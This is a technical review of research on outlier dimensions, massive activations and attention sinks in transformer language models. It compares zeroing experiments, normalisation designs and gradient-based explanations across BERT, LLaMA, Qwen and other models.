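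To see when outliers form, Kovaleva and colleagues trained a BERT-medium from scratch and saved it every 2,000 steps. Some scaling factors and biases began to drift away from the rest after about 50,000 steps, at about the time the loss began to fall. By the end of training, one dimension (417) met their criterion for both $\gamma$ and $\beta$, whereas the published BERT-medium has two outlier dimensions. Puccetti and colleagues point out that the warm-up phase also ended at around 50,000 steps, which could account for both the drift and the fall in loss. The timing is therefore not strong evidence that outliers help the model to learn.

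Puccetti and colleagues used a public series of BERT-base checkpoints covering two million training steps. They fine-tuned each checkpoint on MNLI and then zeroed its outliers, 218 and 674. Removing 218 began to hurt performance after about 80,000 steps, but removing 674 alone did not hurt it at that stage. The damage from removing 218, alone or with 674, mostly grew until about step one million and then fluctuated. Unusual weights and the model's dependence on them therefore don't have to appear at the same time, and two outliers in the same model can develop differently.

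### What zeroing does inside a post-LN layer

A BERT layer normalises twice, once after attention and once after the feed-forward block. With $h$ for the hidden state of a token as it enters the layer,

$$a=\mathrm{LN}_1\big(h+\mathrm{Attn}(h)\big),\qquad h'=\mathrm{LN}_2\big(a+\mathrm{FF}(a)\big),$$

where Attn also draws on the hidden states of the other tokens. Kovaleva and colleagues zero $\gamma_i$ and $\beta_i$ in $\mathrm{LN}_2$ and leave $\mathrm{LN}_1$ alone. Suppose they have done so in the previous layer, so that $h_i=0$ for every token.

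The attention block is the first to receive the altered vector. It multiplies $h$ by several matrices, and for each such matrix $W$ the product changes from $hW$ to

$$hW-h_iW_i,$$

where $h$ and $h_i$ are the original values and $W_i$ is row $i$ of the matrix. If $h_i$ used to be nearly the same for all tokens, the missing term is nearly a constant vector. Losing it is like deleting a bias that the block had throughout training. If $h_i$ varied between tokens, the block also loses whatever that variation told it.

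In the residual addition that follows, coordinate $i$ of the sum now contains only the attention block's output, instead of that output plus $h_i$.

This changes the statistics that $\mathrm{LN}_1$ computes. Suppose coordinate $i$ used to lie $k$ standard deviations from the token's mean, and it now lies close to the mean. The variance then falls by a share of about $k^2/d$, and division by the smaller $\sigma$ enlarges the deviation of every other coordinate by a factor of about

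$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-k^2/d}}.$$

With $d=768$, that is an increase of 7 percent for $k=10$ and 44 percent for $k=20$. The error differs between tokens because $k$ does.

The zeroed coordinate becomes non-zero again after $\mathrm{LN}_1$, which still has its own $\gamma_i$ and $\beta_i$. Kovaleva and colleagues list 308 and 381 among the outliers of $\mathrm{LN}_1$ too. The feed-forward block therefore receives a non-zero value at coordinate $i$, calculated without the contribution from $h_i$. $\mathrm{LN}_2$ sets the coordinate to zero again at the end of the layer, but by then the other 767 coordinates also differ from what the next layer received in training.

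These steps follow from the formulas, but we can only infer how much of the damage comes from the missing block input, the missing residual value and the changed $\sigma$. Kovaleva and colleagues did not run experiments that could separate these effects, such as zeroing the coordinate while holding $\sigma$ at its original value. They also did not measure $k$, so the percentages above illustrate how large an effect could be.

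The best support for the role of $\sigma$ comes from newer, pre-LN models. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, found that coordinates that are large for most tokens have tiny normalisation weights, for example 0.006 where the average is about 1. Such a coordinate enters the root mean square at full size and so shrinks all the others, and then $\gamma$ removes most of it from the block's input. Qiu and colleagues infer that it mainly sets the scale of the other coordinates. BERT's dimension 381 shows a mild version of the pattern, with scaling factors between 0.19 and 0.55 where the layer averages lie between 0.63 and 0.87. The parallel is imperfect, because in a post-LN model such as BERT a small $\gamma$ also shrinks the coordinate on the residual path, which reduces its influence on the next $\sigma$.

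### Position

Several groups have asked what the outlier dimensions carry that makes BERT depend on them. Working at the same time as Kovaleva and colleagues, Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020), in *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, traced the outliers to position. BERT and RoBERTa add a learned vector to each token to mark its place in the text. In the BERT-base that Luo and colleagues examined, coordinate 557 held the smallest value in 96.6 percent of all hidden states, and the vector for the first position had its smallest value at the same coordinate. (The number differs from 308 and 381, presumably because they used another version of BERT-base. For RoBERTa both groups found 77 and 588.)

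Luo and colleagues then trained a linear classifier to predict a token's position from its hidden state. They scored each coordinate's contribution as $|w_i v_i|$, the magnitude of its classifier weight times its value, and the outliers scored high. This is weak evidence that the outliers encode position, since a coordinate with a huge value can score high even if that value hardly varies with position.

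Their retraining experiment is stronger. They trained one RoBERTa-base with position vectors and one without, and only the model with position vectors developed an outlier, at coordinate 81. But a model without position vectors cannot tell the order of the words, and its perplexity was 354.0, against 4.3 for the normal model. It may have developed no outliers because it lacked position vectors or because it had learned so much less.

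In an August 2021 blog post, Kovaleva and colleagues disputed the positional account. They plotted the weights of BERT's embedding layer and found an extreme value at dimension 308 only in the layer's LayerNorm, not in the position vectors. They suggested that this LayerNorm produces the outliers, which then spread through the network. This is hard to reconcile with their own paper, where they zeroed the embedding weights at the outlier dimensions together with the LayerNorm weights that follow, and concluded that the embedding layer did not cause the distortion. The origin of the outliers remains unsettled.

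Luo and colleagues also zeroed outliers, but with little harm. They ran the model normally, set the outlier coordinates to zero in the final hidden states, averaged these states over each sentence and trained a new linear classifier on the averages. RoBERTa's accuracy on the sentiment task SST-2 went from 88.4 to 88.7 percent. When Puccetti and colleagues zeroed the same two dimensions in every layer of a fine-tuned RoBERTa, accuracy on SST-2 fell from 95.0 to 68.8 percent. A classifier trained on the final vectors can do without these coordinates, even though *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task Specific Knowledge* (Rudman and Chen, 2023) found that one outlier dimension can sometimes complete a task almost alone. The results differ partly because the new classifier could adapt to the missing values. The rest of the difference is consistent with the finding that zeroing only BERT's last layer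 is harmless.

### Token frequency

Puccetti and colleagues found that in BERT-base, the size of a token's value at the outlier coordinates correlated with how often the token appeared in BERT's training text. The correlation reached about 0.5, far higher than for random coordinates. For dimension 381, it was highest in layers 4 to 6, where zeroing the dimension also did the most harm. For dimension 308, it was highest in the early layers, but zeroing did the most harm in the late ones. Token frequency is therefore a reasonable explanation for dimension 381 but a poor one for 308.

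The outliers also affect attention. In many heads of BERT's tenth layer, most tokens attend to the same few targets, usually punctuation or the special markers BERT adds at the start and end of its input. This pattern resembles what later authors call an attention sink. When Puccetti and colleagues zeroed the outliers, it disappeared in the example they plotted. Across 1,500 longer samples, tokens with large outlier values tended to attract more attention, although the correlation was negative in some early and late layers. Puccetti and colleagues hypothesise that losing the pattern could explain the damage on GLUE.

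To test whether frequency causes outliers, they trained three BERT-medium models on different versions of the same text and measured accuracy on MNLI:

| Training text | Full model | Most harmful outlier removed |
|---|---|---|
| Separator marker after every sentence | 79.6 | 66.9 |
| Separator marker only after every 256 tokens | 79.2 | 47.4 |
| Marker after every sentence, many common words replaced by rare ones | 76.8 | 74.4 |

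The last model fits the frequency account, since its training text had a flatter distribution of words and no outlier became very important. But that text was also partly scrambled, and Puccetti and colleagues acknowledge that the weaker effect might reflect a weaker model. The second model fits less well with their view that the separator marker contributes to the outliers through its high frequency. The marker appeared about ten times less often in its training than in the first model's, yet the second model depended far more on its outlier. Their explanation is that a model with a single outlier probably relies on it more.

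Puccetti and colleagues also had some success outside language. When they zeroed two dimensions in a vision transformer, it lost 7.6 points on a 100-class image task and almost nothing on a 10-class task. They found no outliers in models trained on proteins and on speech, which they attribute to those models' small vocabularies of 30 to 40 tokens. Their results look neat partly because they count a dimension as an outlier only if removing it does at least five times more damage on a chosen task, which makes outliers harmful to remove by definition.

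### Scaling factors as amplifiers

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Suppression*, also studied outliers because of the errors they cause in low-bit storage. They took a BERT fine-tuned for sentiment and compared LayerNorm's output with its scaling factors. Both had extreme values at the same coordinates, including 308. They concluded that $\gamma$ amplifies outliers that already exist in the normalised vector. To remove the amplification they divided it out:

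$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x)=\gamma\odot\Big(\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}+\frac{\beta}{\gamma}\Big).$$

The part in brackets has milder outliers. When rounded to 6 bits, it had a cosine similarity of about 99 percent to the exact values in every layer, compared with 93 to 99 percent for the ordinary output. Wei and colleagues then moved $\gamma$ out of the LayerNorm by folding one copy into the next block's matrix and multiplying the residual path by another. This gets around the difficulty of folding $\gamma$ away in post-LN models, and the full-precision model still computes the same function.

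A BERT in which every output $\gamma$ equals one can therefore behave identically to the original, so the model depends on the value that reaches the blocks and the residual sum, not on the size of $\gamma$ by itself. The amplifier account also covers only some of the outliers. In the LayerNorms that Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed, for instance, $\gamma$ at dimension 381 is always below average.

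Extreme values also differ in how much they matter. Wei and colleagues capped the values inside the feed-forward block of a RoBERTa fine-tuned on QNLI. Reducing values between 10 and 100 to 10 left accuracy at 91.02 percent, and only about 3 percent of tokens had values in that range. A more severe cap lowered accuracy to 85.93 percent. The first result doesn't conflict with the damage from zeroing, because these values are in a different part of the network from the outlier dimensions and are still large when capped at 10.

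*Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) found that $\gamma$ plays a similar role in LLaMA-13B, a pre-LN model. The number of outlier coordinates rose sharply as hidden states passed through the first layer's RMSNorm, and replacing the unusual scaling factors with fixed values noticeably reduced that number.

### Zeroing outliers in newer models

Recent experiments mostly use text generators, which differ from BERT in training and architecture. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) tested eight of them, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They counted a dimension as an outlier if its median value over 50,000 text fragments was among the most extreme 1 percent of all values in the last layer. Each model had 4 to 38 such dimensions, most of which were not outliers in earlier layers.

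Zeroing these outlier dimensions in the last layer reduced next-word prediction accuracy from 43.0 to 34.3 percent in Pythia-12B, from 49.2 to 41.8 in Llama-3-8B and from 49.9 to 32.2 in Qwen-14B. In OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, accuracy fell by less than half a point, although these two models had the most extreme outliers relative to their other values. Zeroing the same number of random dimensions never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percent. The finding of Kovaleva and colleagues therefore holds in most of these models, but dimensions with large values are not always important.

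The damage appears to have different causes in BERT and the newer models. In BERT, zeroing the outlier LayerNorm weights in the last layer alone does little damage. In most of the newer models, the last-layer outliers feed directly into the word scores and raise the scores of common words such as "the" and "in". When Macocco and colleagues kept only the outliers and zeroed everything else, Pythia-12B predicted just 195 different tokens, compared with 7,504 for the full model. With the outliers removed, it predicted 11,116, including more rare ones.

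Puccetti and colleagues had seen the opposite in BERT, which predicted common tokens more often after its outliers were zeroed. Macocco and colleagues suggest that differences in the models and in the definitions of outliers may explain this. Where the outliers are zeroed probably matters too. Zeroing them in the last layer of a text generator removes their direct contribution to the word scores but leaves all earlier computation intact, whereas zeroing them in every layer of BERT disturbs the earlier computation too. A model that can no longer use the context well may default to common words.

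## How massive activations and attention sinks depend on normalisation

Massive activations and attention sinks usually occur at the same few tokens in Llama-style models. Sun, Canziani and colleagues worked out how massive activations lead to sinks in trained Llama and Qwen models. They then trained their own models with different kinds of normalisation to see whether sinks need massive activations. Changing the normalisation made the largest activation 7 to 41 times smaller, but the sinks remained.

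### How the large values arise

Llama 2 7B has 64 blocks if attention and feed-forward blocks are counted separately. Block 4, a feed-forward block, writes huge values to a few coordinates of the first token, whose hidden state was of ordinary size until then. The blocks that follow add amounts 100 to 1,000 times smaller to those coordinates, so the values stay almost unchanged in the residual stream through most of the network. Block 62 then adds values of about the same size with the opposite sign, which cancels them before the model makes its prediction. In Qwen3 8B, which has 72 blocks, the large values appear at block 14 and disappear at blocks 70 and 72.

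A feed-forward block in these models multiplies two transformed copies of its input together:

$$\mathrm{FF}(\tilde h)=W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\tilde h)\odot W_{\text{up}}\tilde h\big),$$

where $\tilde h$ is the normalised hidden state and SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that SiLU has almost no effect on the tokens that develop massive activations. Without it, every output coordinate is a sum of products of pairs of input coordinates. At the affected coordinates, a single direction $s$ dominates this sum, so that

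$$\mathrm{FF}(\tilde h)_k\approx\lambda_k\,(s\cdot\tilde h)^2=\lambda_k\,d\cos^2\theta.$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between $\tilde h$ and $s$, and $\lambda_k$ is a large number set by the weights. (The paper prints the last expression with $\sqrt d\cos\theta$, apparently by mistake, since a normalised vector has length $\sqrt d$.) For a random direction, $\cos^2\theta$ averages $1/d$, so the output is about $\lambda_k$. With $d=4{,}096$ and $\cos\theta=0.5$, it is about 1,000 times larger. The affected coordinates share nearly the same $s$, which explains why they grow together and in fixed proportions.

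Shi and colleagues also traced the large values to one early feed-forward block, in layer 7 of Qwen3-4B. They attribute part of the amplification to the RMSNorm just before it, whose largest scaling factors fall on coordinates where the first token is strong. This disagrees less than it seems to with the analysis by Sun, Canziani and colleagues, because they had already folded the scaling factors into the next matrix, which can be done without changing the block's output.

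The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention weight is always 1 and each attention block applies the same linear map to it in every text. The early maps turn it towards $s$. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues tried every item in Llama 2 7B's vocabulary in first position, 31,887 of the 32,000 developed massive activations. Most of the other 113 were rare characters whose embeddings had barely moved from their starting values. The same vocabulary items rarely developed massive activations in later positions.

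Full stops and line breaks develop massive activations in a similar way to the first token. Their embeddings point in almost the same direction as the vector of scaling factors, so the early normalisation layers produce larger outputs for them than for other tokens. In many early heads, these tokens then attend mainly to themselves, as the first token has to.

### What RMSNorm does to a token with large values

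Suppose a hidden state has 4,096 coordinates, two of magnitude 1,000 and the rest of magnitude 1. Its root mean square is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\cdot 1000^2+4094\cdot 1^2}{4096}}\approx 22.1.$$

Before applying the scaling factors, RMSNorm outputs about 45.2 for each of the two large values and about 0.045 for the ordinary coordinates. The ordinary coordinates would come out at about 1 in a token without large values, or in this token if its large values were set to zero. The next block therefore receives this token's ordinary coordinates at about 1/22 of their usual size.

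The output has three properties that matter for attention. It is bounded, because no coordinate can exceed $\sqrt{4096}=64$. It is sparse, because two coordinates supply 99.8 percent of its squared length. It is nearly constant across tokens with the same large values, since the outputs for two such tokens have a cosine similarity of about 0.998 even when their ordinary coordinates are unrelated. Sun, Canziani and colleagues saw this in Llama 2 7B, where tokens with massive activations differed before block 4 and pointed in almost the same direction after it.

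Repeating the calculation for other sizes shows how quickly the effect saturates:

| Size of the two large values | Root mean square | Large values after RMSNorm | Other values after RMSNorm | Cosine similarity of two such tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.02 | 9.8 | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 2.4 | 41.2 | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 22.1 | 45.2 | 0.045 | 0.998 |
| 10,000 | 221 | 45.3 | 0.0045 | 0.99998 |

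Growth from 10 to 100 transforms what the next block receives. Growth from 1,000 to 10,000 hardly changes it.

An attention head turns each normalised hidden state into a query, a key and a value. Token $t$ attends to token $j$ according to the dot product of $t$'s query with $j$'s key, and softmax turns these scores into weights that sum to one. For the token in the example, the key is

$$k\approx 45.2\,(w_a+w_b),$$

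where $w_a$ and $w_b$ are the two rows of the key matrix that belong to the large coordinates. If the rows have similar lengths and unrelated directions, the other 4,094 coordinates together contribute a vector only about 5 percent as long. The token's key is therefore almost the same in every text.

A head has a sink if its queries usually match this fixed key better than they match the keys of ordinary tokens. If 63 other tokens all have equal scores, the sink's score needs to be only $\ln 63\approx 4.1$ higher than theirs to take half the attention. Heads without a sink receive the same normalised vector from the massive activation, but their weights produce queries that don't favour its key.

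Sink tokens also tend to have unusually short value vectors. A head that directs most of a token's attention to the sink therefore adds little to that token's residual stream and is effectively switched off for that token.

### Training models with different normalisation

Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested which parts of this mechanism are necessary by training 7-billion-parameter Llama-style models from scratch and changing one design choice at a time. They report training on 100 billion tokens, but the settings in their appendix (5,000 steps of 2 million tokens) come to 10 billion. They measure the sink rate as Gu and colleagues do, except that any token in the first half of the text can be the sink.

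| Normalisation | Perplexity | Sink rate | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-LN: RMSNorm on each block's input | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich norm: RMSNorm on each block's input and output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| QKNorm variant: RMSNorm on outputs, and on the input side only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh in place of RMSNorm | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

Sandwich norm limits what a block can add to the residual stream. With 4,096 coordinates, a normalised output cannot exceed 64 times the scaling factor at any coordinate, so a single block cannot add values in the thousands unless its learned scaling factor is very large. Values can still build up over several blocks, which may be how this model reached 520.

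DynamicTanh, which applies $\tanh(\alpha x)$ to each coordinate separately, removes the benefit of large values instead. With $\alpha=1$, it maps the large values in the example vector to 1.00 and the ordinary values to 0.76, so the result is far from sparse. A smaller $\alpha$ would shrink the ordinary values in every token, so the first token would not stand out in the same way. Yet the DynamicTanh model had the highest sink rate of the four, and its sink was still the first token. Sun, Canziani and colleagues attribute this to "alternative strategies" that they do not identify.

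They also write that DynamicTanh prevents massive activations entirely, but their numbers don't fully support this. Both 153 and 520 are above the usual threshold of 100 for massive activations, and the paper doesn't give the medians needed to check the rest of the definition. Only the QKNorm variant is clearly below the threshold. The results do establish that activations in the thousands depend on the normalisation design and that sinks can form without activations that large. The conference version of the paper, *Anatomy of Massive Activations and Attention Sinks* (2026), likewise identifies pre-LN as the choice that makes massive activations and sinks occur together.

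Small differences in the table mean little because the paper reports only one value per setting. Changing one optimiser setting in the standard model moved its sink rate from 46.0 to 49.0 percent, so the drop to 44.7 percent under sandwich norm could easily be noise. Sun, Canziani and colleagues also infer from the QKNorm variant that massive activations exist mainly to influence queries and keys. But as they describe it, this variant also removes input normalisation from the value vectors and the feed-forward blocks, so it cannot isolate the role of queries and keys.

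The feed-forward block matters less than its role in the mechanism suggests. The largest activation still reached 3,369 in models with an older feed-forward design, which does not multiply two transformed copies of the input. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues replaced every feed-forward block with a single linear layer, the largest activation was 688, and in a model made only of attention blocks it was 637. Both models had more sinks than the standard one (58.9 and 73.9 percent). These simpler blocks build up large values gradually over many layers, whereas the usual feed-forward block can do so in one step.

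### Why attention sinks form

Gu and colleagues had explained sinks by softmax. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so they have to go somewhere even when there is nothing useful to retrieve. They describe the sink as a key bias: its key collects the surplus attention, while its value contributes almost nothing. In their experiments, sinks disappeared when they replaced softmax with sigmoid attention, which doesn't require the weights to sum to one. This account is compatible with the mechanism above, since it explains why a model would have a sink and the mechanism explains how a pre-LN model builds one.

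Gating experiments by Sun, Canziani and colleagues support the idea that attention sinks let a model switch off individual heads. The researchers multiplied each head's output by a value calculated from the current hidden state. The sink rate fell from 46.0 to 6.4 percent and the largest activation from 3,818 to 186, while perplexity stayed at 10.1. When the multipliers did not depend on the input, the sink rate was between 41 and 44 percent. Models seem to have little need for sinks when they can reduce a head's output directly, depending on the text.

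Heads also need enough dimensions to separate the sink's key from all the others. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues reduced each head from 128 dimensions to 8, the sink rate fell to 4.1 percent. Perplexity rose to 11.3, so part of the fall may be because the model was weaker.

Shi and colleagues reject the softmax explanation and argue that massive activations cause sinks by making the first token's hidden state nearly identical in every text. In Qwen3-4B, strong sinks follow the layer where the massive activation appears. But their attention maps also show a sink within that layer, where the attention block runs before the feed-forward block that creates the massive activation. They say the first token's direction had already become rigid. If so, this sink did not need the massive activation. The QKNorm variant, which has sinks but no massive activations, is stronger evidence against the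 claim that sinks generally depend on massive activations.

To test how much a trained model relies on the sink token, they zeroed part or all of the first token's input to each attention block, starting at the layer where the massive activation forms. Zeroing the 10 percent of coordinates with the largest scaling factors weakened the sink and raised the average score on five benchmarks slightly, from 64.43 to 64.91. Zeroing all the coordinates reduced the average to 37.89. A model fine-tuned with all the coordinates zeroed scored 62.24, so training could make up most of the loss.

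Attention mixes information between tokens, and too much mixing would make their hidden states alike. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* (2026) proposes that sinks reduce mixing among ordinary tokens, while massive activations reduce mixing between the sink token and the rest. In the paper's experiments, removing the sink token's value vector could restore sinks even with massive activations fully suppressed. That result fits the key-bias account, since attending to a token with no value vector adds nothing to a head's output.

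The theory also predicts that gates can remove massive activations while largely preserving sinks, but Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that their input-dependent gates removed both. The position of the gate may explain the difference. A gate on a head's output can serve the same function as a sink, but if a gate only shrinks value vectors, the head's attention must still go somewhere.

### Gradients as a reason for the large values

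The forward mechanism does not explain why training pushes activations into the thousands, since growth beyond about 1,000 barely changes the next block's input. In *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, Chen, Lin and Yao (2026) look for the reason in the backward pass, which computes how a change in each hidden state would affect the loss.

A head's output for token $t$ is the weighted sum $y_t=\sum_s a_{ts}v_s$, where $a_{ts}$ is the attention that $t$ gives to $s$ and $v_s$ is the value vector of $s$. The gradient of the loss $\mathcal L$ with respect to a value vector is therefore

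$$\nabla_{v_s}\mathcal L=\sum_{t\ge s}a_{ts}\,\nabla_{y_t}\mathcal L.$$

The gradient from each later token flows back to $s$ in proportion to the attention that token gave it. Suppose $s$ is the first token in a 2,048-token text and every token gives it 30 percent of its attention. The attention weights on $s$ then add up to 614, whereas those on the average token add up to 1. Any component that the later gradients share is multiplied by 614 when it reaches $s$, while unrelated components partly cancel and grow only about 14-fold.

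Chen and colleagues call this concentration a gradient sink. They measured it in two models of their own and four trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. At the input to the attention block, the first token's gradient was typically 10 to 100 times the average for the next 31 tokens. They measured the four trained models after training, so the gradients during training may have been different.

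RMSNorm links these gradients to the size of the hidden state. On its way back through the layer, a gradient grows by a factor of at most

$$\frac{\max_i|\gamma_i|}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}.$$

If every scaling factor is 1, RMSNorm reduces the gradient for the vector in the worked example, which has a root mean square of 22.1, to at most one twenty-second of its size. For an ordinary token with a root mean square of 1, the gradient may pass through in full. A massive activation can therefore protect earlier layers from the concentrated gradient. In the models that Chen and colleagues trained, the attention block amplified gradients most at the first token, and the RMSNorm before it also damped them most there, so the total gradient in the residual stream changed little across most layers.

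If massive activations exist to damp gradients, then damping the gradients in another way should make them smaller. Chen and colleagues tested this with V-scale, which multiplies each value vector $v$ by

$$\frac{\|v\|^2}{\|v\|^2+C},$$

where training adjusts the constant $C$ for each head. Short value vectors, such as those of sink tokens, then pass back much less gradient. In a model with 0.3 billion parameters, the median ratio between the first token's gradient and its neighbours' fell from 40.3 to 5.6. The sinks stayed strong and the first token's activations shrank. The largest reduction was in the feed-forward outputs, which V-scale does not change directly.

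V-scale also shortens value vectors in the forward pass, which alone could have caused the effect. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a control model that used the original value vectors in the forward pass and V-scale's rule only for the gradients. Its massive activations also shrank, and it kept most of its sinks. This is the best evidence so far that gradients contribute to massive activations. Chen and colleagues tested only Llama-style models and did not rule out other influences, such as the optimiser or numerical precision.

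They propose that sinks produce massive activations, the reverse of the causal direction that Shi and colleagues propose. Each direction could hold at a different stage. During training, a sink's gradients may make the hidden state larger, and in the finished model that hidden state provides the sink's fixed key.

One result from Sun, Canziani and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the gradient account. When they trained a model only on predictions from position 1,024 onwards, its sink rate dropped to 13.0 percent, but its largest activation rose tenfold to 38,470. Weaker sinks should have left less gradient to damp, so a larger activation is unexpected. But they measured sink rates on 64-token texts, and this model was never trained to predict tokens that early in a text. It could still have had strong sinks in longer texts, in which case the two results would not conflict.

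### What limits the growth

The gradient bound explains why massive activations become large, but not why they stop growing. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) found that their growth is limited by weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks weights slightly at every training step. They continued training a 51-million-parameter model, whose massive activation was near its peak, under several settings. Without weight decay, the median activation kept rising. With weight decay and a constant learning rate, it fell by 11 percent. The peak size was roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is now the strength of the decay, so making the decay four times stronger would roughly halve the peak.

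Sun, Canziani and colleagues found an effect in the same direction in much larger models. Turning off weight decay raised the largest activation from 3,818 to 12,275, while the sink rate fell to 33.8 percent and perplexity rose to 10.4. Doubling the training budget lowered the largest activation to 1,848, while the sink rate rose to 63.3 percent. Larger massive activations were therefore not associated with more sinks or better predictions.

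McClendon and colleagues also argue that the damping depends on the token's overall root mean square rather than on any particular coordinate, which the bound already implies. Their first test adds little evidence, because zeroing the largest coordinate changed the root mean square by only about 5 percent. The product of gradient and root mean square stayed between 0.89 and 0.95 across the coordinates they zeroed, but with so small a change it would have stayed nearly constant even if the gradient had not responded.

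In a second, more informative test, they enlarged either the largest coordinate alone or the top 16 together, raising the root mean square by the same amount, and then resumed training. Training removed 73 percent of the excess in the first case and 71 percent in the second. This supports their view for small models, in which many coordinates have similar sizes. It may not hold for larger or longer-trained models, in which a few coordinates dominate. In Pythia-410m, an openly released model, the top three coordinates' share of the sink token's squared length rose from 55 to 99 percent between training steps 16,000 and 143,000.

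Which coordinates are involved appears to be largely a matter of chance. Three versions of Pythia-410m that differ only in their random seed share none of their top three coordinates. Kovaleva and colleagues had similarly found that different copies of BERT-base have their outliers in different places. McClendon and colleagues conclude that the sink will re-form on other coordinates if a few are suppressed, but their seed comparison does not test this. When they zeroed the weights that write a massive activation and resumed training, the activation returned at the same coordinate.

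### Outlier-driven rescaling

Qiu and colleagues propose that outliers are useful in the forward pass because they reduce other values. They call this outlier-driven rescaling. In softmax, a sink's high score reduces the weight of every other token, and in RMSNorm, an outlier reduces every other coordinate. If one of 4,096 coordinates has magnitude 64 and the rest have magnitude 1, the root mean square is about $\sqrt 2$, so the ordinary coordinates shrink from 1 to 0.71. The tiny scaling factors at outlier dimensions then remove most of the outlier itself.

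The hypothesis covers both outlier dimensions and massive activations, and some recent models have only outlier dimensions. OpenAI's GPT-OSS has a learned sink built into its attention, and its real tokens have neither attention sinks nor massive activations. Qwen3-Next has gated attention, weaker sinks and no activation above 38.5. In both models, a few dimensions are still far larger than the others for nearly all tokens. Built-in sinks and attention gates can apparently replace massive activations, but they do not remove the need for outlier dimensions.

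Qiu and colleagues tested the hypothesis by training models with 2 billion parameters on 120 billion tokens. In some models, they clipped the residual stream, capping every value at a fixed size. In others, they replaced RMSNorm with DynamicTanh or added GatedNorm, which multiplies each normalised coordinate by a number between 0 and 1 that it calculates from the normalised vector. Lower loss is better.

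| Model | Largest activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard pre-LN | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Clipped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| Clipped at 100 | – | diverged |
| DynamicTanh | 73 | 2.216 |
| Gated attention | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Gated attention, clipped at 10 | 10 | 1.960 |
| Gated attention and GatedNorm | 430 | 1.951 |
| Gated attention and DynamicTanh | 32 | 2.041 |
| Gated attention and gated DynamicTanh | 53 | 1.969 |

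Clipping at 100 made training fail in the standard model, but with gated attention even clipping at 10 worsened the result by only 0.003. Gates also recovered most of the performance lost with DynamicTanh. These results fit the hypothesis that training benefits from some way of rescaling a token's values according to its content. Outliers and gates both provide this rescaling, so "essential" in the paper's title can describe the rescaling but not the outliers. Qiu and colleagues say they did not investigate why training needs the rescaling.

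They also moved the outliers out of the hidden states by adding a learned multiplier for each coordinate just before RMSNorm in a model with gated attention. The model could then enlarge a coordinate inside the normalisation layer without keeping it large in the residual stream. The largest activation fell from 2,800 to 640, and the loss improved slightly, from 1.957 to 1.954. In a larger model with the same addition, one coordinate had a multiplier of 7.19 before the division and a scaling factor of 0.06 after it. The model was enlarging the coordinate to set the scale and then discarding most of it, as the hypothesis predicts.

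Qiu and colleagues conflict most clearly with Sun, Canziani and colleagues over DynamicTanh. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that it matched RMSNorm, with a perplexity of 10.0 against 10.1. Qiu and colleagues found that it raised the loss by 0.252 (their table says 0.259), which increases perplexity by about 29 percent. The learning rate may explain much of the difference. Qiu and colleagues tried four rates between 0.0005 and 0.004, and the plain DynamicTanh model trained successfully only at the lowest. Sun, Canziani and colleagues normally used 0.0003, which is lower than all four. DynamicTanh may work well only with small training steps, which would support the claim that rescaling stabilises training but weaken the claim that quality depends on rescaling. The models also differ in size, and neither group tested the other's settings.

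The two groups also differ on whether limiting outliers does harm. The QKNorm variant trained normally and its values never exceeded 92, yet clipping at 100 made the standard model of Qiu and colleagues diverge. Clipping cuts off large values as they form but keeps the standard design that leads the model to produce them. A different normalisation design changes how useful large values are to the model, so a low maximum does not necessarily mean that the model has lost anything it was using.

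## Zeroing massive activations compared with fixing them at their average

Sun and colleagues found that setting at most four activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero destroys its predictions, while setting the same activations to their averages changes almost nothing. Models trained with a different normalisation design can predict text well without activations in the thousands, but models that have already learned to produce such activations perform much worse when these are removed.

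### The two interventions on LLaMA 2

Sun and colleagues first measured how much massive activations vary between texts. Over 100 texts, the two largest in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 and −1,507, with standard deviations of 141 and 83, or about 5.5 percent of their size. In LLaMA2-13B, they averaged −1,278 and −788 and varied by only 1 percent. Ordinary activations vary far more relative to their size. One in LLaMA2-7B, for example, averaged −0.14 with a standard deviation of 0.6.

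They then changed these values once, in the hidden state where they first appear (layer 2 in the 7B model and layer 4 in the 13B model), and let the rest of the model run normally. They changed up to four values per text in the 7B model and two in the 13B model. Later blocks add comparatively little to these coordinates, so a single change affects most of the network. The table shows perplexity on three collections of text and average accuracy on five question-answering tasks.

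| Model | Massive activations | WikiText | C4 | PG-19 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | unchanged | 5.47 | 7.85 | 8.57 | 68.95% |
| | set to zero | infinite | infinite | infinite | 36.75% |
| | set to average | 5.47 | 7.86 | 8.59 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | unchanged | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.94% |
| | set to zero | 5,729 | 5,526 | 4,759 | 37.50% |
| | set to average | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.92% |

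Guessing would score about 40 percent on these tasks, so the zeroed models had lost all measurable ability. The infinite perplexities probably come from numerical overflow. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the intervention on LLaMA2-7B and measured a perplexity of 8,115 on WikiText.

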